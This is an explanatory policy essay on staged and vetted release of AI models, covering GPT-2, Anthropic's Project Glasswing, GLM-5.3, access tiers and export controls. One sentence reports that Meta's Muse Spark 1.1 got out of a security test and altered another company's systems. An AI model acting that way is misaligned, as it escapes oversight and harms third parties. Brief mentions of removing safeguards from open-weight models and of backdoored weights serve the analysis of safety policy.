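The food delivery company DoorDash received a similar letter in July. The House China Select Committee's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* warns that the Chinese models lack guardrails against people using AI to inject malicious code or attack AI systems.

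These companies may be using Chinese models for reasons other than trust in the developers. Airbnb gave speed and price as its reasons. The House China Select Committee itself says that American companies shouldn't have to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and Chinese ones. A company may also let a model answer questions about bookings but refuse to give it access to its payment system.

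Distrust of AI companies can draw people to open weights. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. They analysed 134 much-discussed posts and a sample of their comments from March 2023 to January 2025. One member complained that unannounced changes to a company's API had broken their work. Another used a model in therapy and had to keep patients' information private. A third did not want to send personal data to "some American company that's getting rich off my data".

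Cost was another reason. One member calculated that processing eight billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 through the cheapest API. Many also disliked the safety filters on closed models and wanted to set their own limits. They worried little about misuse, arguing that bad actors would exist whether or not open models were available.

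They also disagreed about what openness required. Some, whom Lee and colleagues call purists, wanted everything needed to rebuild a model. The pragmatists were content with weights they could use, and one called the source of a language model "economically useless". They could still prefer a model whose developer explained almost nothing to a well-documented closed one, because nobody could change their copy or take it away. This may help explain why developers with low transparency scores have such popular models.

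The forum's members are enthusiasts, so they can't represent the public, and the posts predate most of the models in use in late 2026. Members also acknowledged that open models were harder to install and often less capable. People deterred by these drawbacks presumably kept using closed services and would be less likely to post on the forum.

Running a model privately reduces the trust a user needs but doesn't eliminate it. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers doesn't have to trust Alibaba with its customers' messages, but it still has to trust that the weights contain no backdoor. Members of r/LocalLLaMA saw a related danger when they discussed what might happen if governments restricted open models. They were willing to download files from established sites such as Hugging Face, but not from "a random torrent".

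## Can access be widened in steps without losing sight of misuse?

A developer can open a model gradually, first to its own staff, then to some outside testers, then to paying customers, and finally to anyone who wants to download the weights. In a staged release, the developer takes each step only after seeing evidence from the one before. It can run the early steps through vetted access, in which applicants say who they are and what they want the model for, and those it approves accept conditions, such as letting it record what they do. Both methods need rules about whom to admit, what to record and when to let in the next group. Developers have been fairly clear about whom they admit, but much vaguer about what would make them widen access again.

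### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of believable text. OpenAI feared that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation, so in February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

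Between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI shared larger versions with research groups. In one of their experiments, 72% of readers found articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. Other researchers showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. Waiting therefore helped OpenAI learn how the model could be misused. OpenAI also looked for actual misuse, and in November reported no strong evidence of any.

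That last finding is weak because OpenAI had published the weights of each version, so it had no record of what people did with them and could only search public forums. The delay also didn't stop others from releasing the model. In August, two computer science graduates published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of computing. GPT-2 shows that a developer can use a delay to gather evidence, but it is a poor test of whether delay prevents harm, since the model was probably too weak to cause much.

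### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and kept its weights private. The company's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes the model as able to outdo nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful auditing, and a 16-year-old flaw in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times.

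Anthropic admitted 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It chose them for the software they look after, because a repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it. It also offered up to $100 million of free use.

Anthropic didn't plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It planned to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and to try those safeguards first on a less dangerous model. This order is sensible because a flaw in the safeguards does less damage when the model is weaker. But Anthropic didn't name a test that the safeguards would have to pass.

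By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to an Anthropic update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Anthropic then expanded the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

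### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Companies often repair their own software without announcing it, so outsiders can't count most of the partners' fixes. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it found in open-source software, which lets outsiders count some of them. The May figures below come from Anthropic and the Cloud Security Alliance, and the later ones from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

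| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's findings, mostly unchecked by people | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as fixed | 97 | 202 | 217 |

In the November figures, maintainers had fixed only 0.57% of the findings, but most of the findings had never reached them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that only 7,349 were in the ledger, and 5,276 remained after duplicates and withdrawn reports were removed. Of these 5,276, maintainers had fixed 217, or about 4%, and had received but not fixed 4,866. Anthropic had yet to report the other 193.

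Even 4% is probably too low. VulnCheck had traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed, and says Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally and in bulk. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products. The partners' 10,000 flaws and the ledger's 217 fixes therefore come from two different collections, although some coverage encourages readers to compare them. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, makes the same point about a later survey, in which partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Fewer than half of the partners in that survey said how many they had fixed.

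Still, repairs are far behind. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Part of the delay is at Anthropic. According to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), it had found over 29,000 candidate flaws by then, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. The rest of the delay is with maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to send reports more slowly.

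Anthropic responded with a free scanner that lets open-source projects receive reports before any human has checked them, leaving volunteers to do the checking. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of the 45 reports they received, rejecting 19 and confirming six as minor flaws. One project is a small sample, but that 24% confirmation rate is far below the 94.2% accuracy that Anthropic states for its findings.

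AI doesn't yet write repairs as well as it finds flaws. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved. The researchers chose hard cases, so the result may not hold for simple ones. Companies repairing their own code have done much better than the ledger suggests. Customers of another Anthropic tool used a public Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which Anthropic says was largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

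### How long was the head start?

Restricting Mythos Preview was meant to let defenders use it before attackers had anything similar. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that comparable models had arrived, and named GLM-5.3, which they had measured as nearly equal to Mythos Preview at building attacks. According to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), Z.ai published the model's weights on 28 August. The defenders' head start therefore lasted 143 days from the announcement on 7 April, plus the few weeks that some partners had used Mythos Preview before then. Anyone willing to use Z.ai's own service could have had GLM-5.3 two weeks before the weights were published.

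| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| From the announcement of Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3's weights | 143 |
| Average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, as of May | 14 |
| Usual wait before the finder of an unpatched flaw makes it public | 90 |
| Typical time to patch a flaw that attackers exploit, according to the rating company Moody's | About 90 |

If maintainers take 14 days to write a repair and users take another 90 to install it, only 39 of the 143 days are left for finding, checking and reporting the flaw. Anthropic therefore had to report it by 16 May for a typical user to be safe when the weights came out. On 22 May, Anthropic expected its open-source findings so far to include nearly 3,900 real and serious flaws. It had reported about 530 of them, roughly one in seven.

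The 14-day average also makes the process look faster than it is, because it can include only flaws that somebody had already patched. In May, only 75 of the 530 had been patched, and slower repairs would have raised the average later. If the two counts in the ledger are comparable, maintainers fixed 105 flaws in the 109 days between 22 May and 8 September. At that rate, they would need almost 14 years to clear the 4,866 reports waiting in November. The ledger misses some fixes, but even at ten times that rate, clearing the reports would take more than a year.

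So the head start was long enough for Mozilla, which could fix its own browser at once, but much too short for thinly staffed open-source projects. Keeping Mythos Preview restricted for longer wouldn't have helped those projects, since the end of the head start depended on Z.ai. They needed more people to check reports and write repairs. Anthropic seems to agree. When it expanded the project, it said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to getting them fixed.

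### Who gets in, and what the developer records

In October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second programme for security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most security work, but approved users face fewer blocks. Todd describes three tiers.

| Tier | Who can join | What members may do | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
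| Defense Access | Operators of critical infrastructure, small security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers who have reported flaws before | Investigate incidents, study malicious software, find and confirm flaws | A few days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Also attack systems whose owners have agreed to a test | A few weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, aircraft or payments between banks | Work with the fewest blocks | Together with the US government |

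Anthropic tested the tiers on simulated multi-stage attacks. The public model refused at the first prompt every time. With Defense Access, the safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attempts. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. Anthropic still blocks ransomware and physical damage in this tier, but otherwise relies on choosing whom to admit and monitoring what they do.

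Members must therefore let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Todd reports that Anthropic expected to offer some customers an option without data retention later in the autumn. A bank would welcome this, but investigators would have much less to examine after an attack.

Vetting checks an organisation when it applies, but a criminal can steal an honest member's password later, as happened with the API key that hackers used for three weeks. Suppose each member has a 1% chance per year of losing control of its account. With n members, the chance that at least one does so is

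1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>.

Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently has a 1% chance of having a password stolen. The chance of at least one theft is then 39% for 50 members and 87% for 200. A group that has grown from about 50 organisations to 200 therefore needs monitoring even if every member is honest. The developer also has to decide what to do when the monitoring finds something. If the developer can close one account quickly, a stolen password need not end the whole programme.

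### What triggers the next step?

Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 in stages, delaying the weights by two weeks while customers could already use the model through its service. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

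Z.ai set a welcome precedent, but it announced the timetable at launch (TechNode, 2026), before it had the evaluation results. An evaluation can trigger a release only if a bad result would stop it, and Z.ai didn't say what result would have done so. Two weeks was also no longer than the average time to patch a single serious flaw.

Z.ai also attached a condition to the release. DeepLearning.AI reported that the weights came under the permissive MIT licence, but the *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face lists a licence specific to the model. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the licence requires a security review only of organisations with a yearly turnover above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. This might improve monitoring at the largest cloud companies, but it doesn't affect a criminal who runs the model on rented chips.

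In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose matching openness to the evidence of safety. Their proposal amounts to four tiers, though they don't number them.

| Model | Who gets access | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Most models, if tests show low risk | Everyone | The weights |
| Models above a safety threshold but with clear scientific benefit | Researchers with checked credentials | The weights, under security rules |
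| Riskier models that researchers still need to study | Approved researchers and developers | Use of the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't hand over the weights |
| Models that no tier makes safe | Nobody outside | Nothing |

Medical databases such as UK Biobank already work like the second tier, admitting researchers who show they can protect the data. The comparison is limited because a leaked medical record harms the person it describes, whereas leaked weights give a working model to anyone who finds them. Meta sent the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later the weights were circulating publicly.

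Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes, the government bodies that evaluate models, to develop the numerical thresholds and specific tests that the proposal leaves open, working with specialists in fields such as biology and computer security. They recommend the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. For example, a developer might claim that publishing a model wouldn't enable an amateur to hack into a hospital, support this with tests on a copy whose safeguards it had removed, and explain why the tests resemble a real attack. Outside experts could then dispute any part of the argument.

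A threshold would have to be more specific than that. A regulator could, for example, forbid publication of any model that takes full control of more than 1% of a set of test programs. On Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 took full control of 4% of the programs and GLM-5.2 of none, so a 1% limit would rule out only GLM-5.3, while a 5% limit would allow both. The proposal explains how to arrange access on each side of such a limit, but people have barely begun to debate where to set it.

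### Rivals, gatekeepers and people left out

An obvious objection is that a careful developer can't stop a rival from releasing an equal model. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, gives the example of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025. OpenAI delayed its release, trained a copy for malicious tasks, and published the weights of gpt-oss after concluding that the model wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

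This weakens the case for restricting a model indefinitely more than the case for restricting it for a few months, provided defenders make use of that time, as Mozilla did. Developers could also agree on a common standard, so that the most careful developers don't lose customers to the least careful. But the standard would have to cover Chinese developers, who published GLM-5.3 and many of the other leading open-weight models.

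Developers also judge their own work. OpenAI ran the tests on gpt-oss and decided what the results meant. Anthropic decides which organisations may use Mythos and which findings to publish, and Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that the company withholds the details and "just says 'trust us'". Some of this secrecy is justified, because a list of unpatched flaws would help attackers. But that doesn't explain why partners' fixes are so poorly counted, since a total reveals nothing about any particular flaw. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might be the best place for this work in the long term.

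Whoever decides on access also gains power over everyone who needs it. Glasswing began with some of the richest companies in the world, several of which compete with firms that weren't admitted. The US government now helps to review applicants for the highest tier, which might be awkward for a foreign telephone company. Publishing the criteria, giving reasons for refusals and allowing appeals to somebody outside the company would reduce the problem. The Defense tier partly addresses it by admitting small hospitals and individual researchers, though a newcomer who has never reported a flaw may struggle to qualify.

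Researchers and poorer countries could lose most from restricted access. Just Security, an American site on law and security, argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build leading models and often can't afford to depend on closed ones. It predicts that they will adapt open models to their own languages and laws, and will use Chinese models if American developers stop publishing weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that a cautious policy could leave most of the world without access to some models.

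A sandbox helps a university that wants to study a model, especially if somebody else pays for the computing. It does less for a health ministry that wants to run the model on its own machines for years, without a foreign company being able to switch it off. For such users, a delayed release of the weights is much better than none. This is a reason to set a review date for each restriction and require the developer to justify continuing it.

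### How American and European rules handle degrees

The US government has a voluntary programme for reviewing the safety of advanced models. Little about it is public, but in August *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reported that it apparently leaves out open-weight models. If so, the programme reviews only models that developers can still repair after release.

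MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got out of a badly configured security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which this rule would have exempted from review. Testers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, which answers some people's objection that testing such a model is pointless because users can remove them.

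Another objection is that the government couldn't enforce a ban on a model that failed. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud service, and American law can reach both. Enforcing the ban there would keep a dangerous model away from ordinary companies and many amateurs. It wouldn't remove existing copies or bind services abroad, so MacCarthy wants an agreement with China.

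Export controls have similar limits. They work well on a hosted model. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the successors to Mythos Preview. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everybody because it couldn't check each user's nationality at login. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown the same night. The department ended the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*).

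The order cut off American customers for up to 18 days, although it wasn't aimed at them. Targeting it more narrowly would have required identity checks on every user, which take time to build. But the order showed that a government can stop access to a hosted model within hours, which would not have been possible by letter for GLM-5.3 after 28 August.

Khawam argues that controls on open-weight models can still work at certain chokepoints. A government can forbid developers in its territory to release weights, and after a release it can put pressure on repositories and cloud companies. Just Security warns that export controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the US. American controls also can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model. The US Treasury secretary has said sanctions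 are "on the table", Lawfare reports, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations have signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

The EU's systemic-risk rules grade models by capability instead, using a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, so they know their duties early. But training compute is only a rough guide to danger. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and reported that the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, an improvement it attributed to later training. A compute threshold would probably have put both versions in the same class, although only the newer one could build the attacks that worried Anthropic.

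For a case like GLM-5.3, the European Commission would have to use its power to classify models that fall below the threshold, and do so before the weights were public. The EU's voluntary code of practice recognises that developers can't easily monitor open-weight models after release, and according to Özcan and colleagues it encourages them to focus on safeguards beforehand. Neither the code nor the threshold requires a developer to start by giving access to a small group.

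### Which steps a developer can take back

| Step | How the developer can reverse it | What it can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Close the account | Answers the user already has |
| Admitting a vetted group | Withdraw its access | Flaws the members found and tools they built |
| Offering a public service | Add filters or switch the model off | Answers, including those that rivals used for distillation |
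| Sending weights to vetted researchers | Ask them to delete the files | Any copy that has leaked |
| Publishing the weights | Not possible | Every copy |

Sending weights to even a few approved researchers is a big step, because a single leak would make them public. A developer that follows the tiers in *Beyond the Binary* would therefore do better to start with the sandbox and send out weights only when the sandbox is too limited for the research. For the same reason, a public service that the developer can shut down may be a safer early step than a download for fifty researchers, even though far more people use it.

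The order also affects what a developer can learn. Suppose a model has a hidden danger with probability q, and that publishing it with this danger would add harm H. Another month of testing would find the danger with probability s, and costs b in lost benefits. Waiting is worthwhile if

q × s × H > b.

With q = 5%, s = 30%, H = 1,000 and b = 10, the left side is 15, so the developer should wait. If the testers have run out of ideas and s falls to 10%, the left side is 5, and the developer should publish. If a rival has already released an equal model, H might fall to 200 because attackers have an alternative, and the left side would be only 3 even with s at 30%. The formula leaves out repairs by defenders. If they are making repairs in the meantime, that is a further reason to wait.

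Testing is more useful than only monitoring customers, because people behave differently when they know the developer can read their requests. A careful criminal may wait for the weights, so logs that show little misuse during the hosted stage are weak evidence of what will happen after publication. Monitoring also takes time. An attack as long as the three-week one with the stolen key could have begun the day Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 and still been under way when the weights were published and the attackers no longer needed Z.ai's service.
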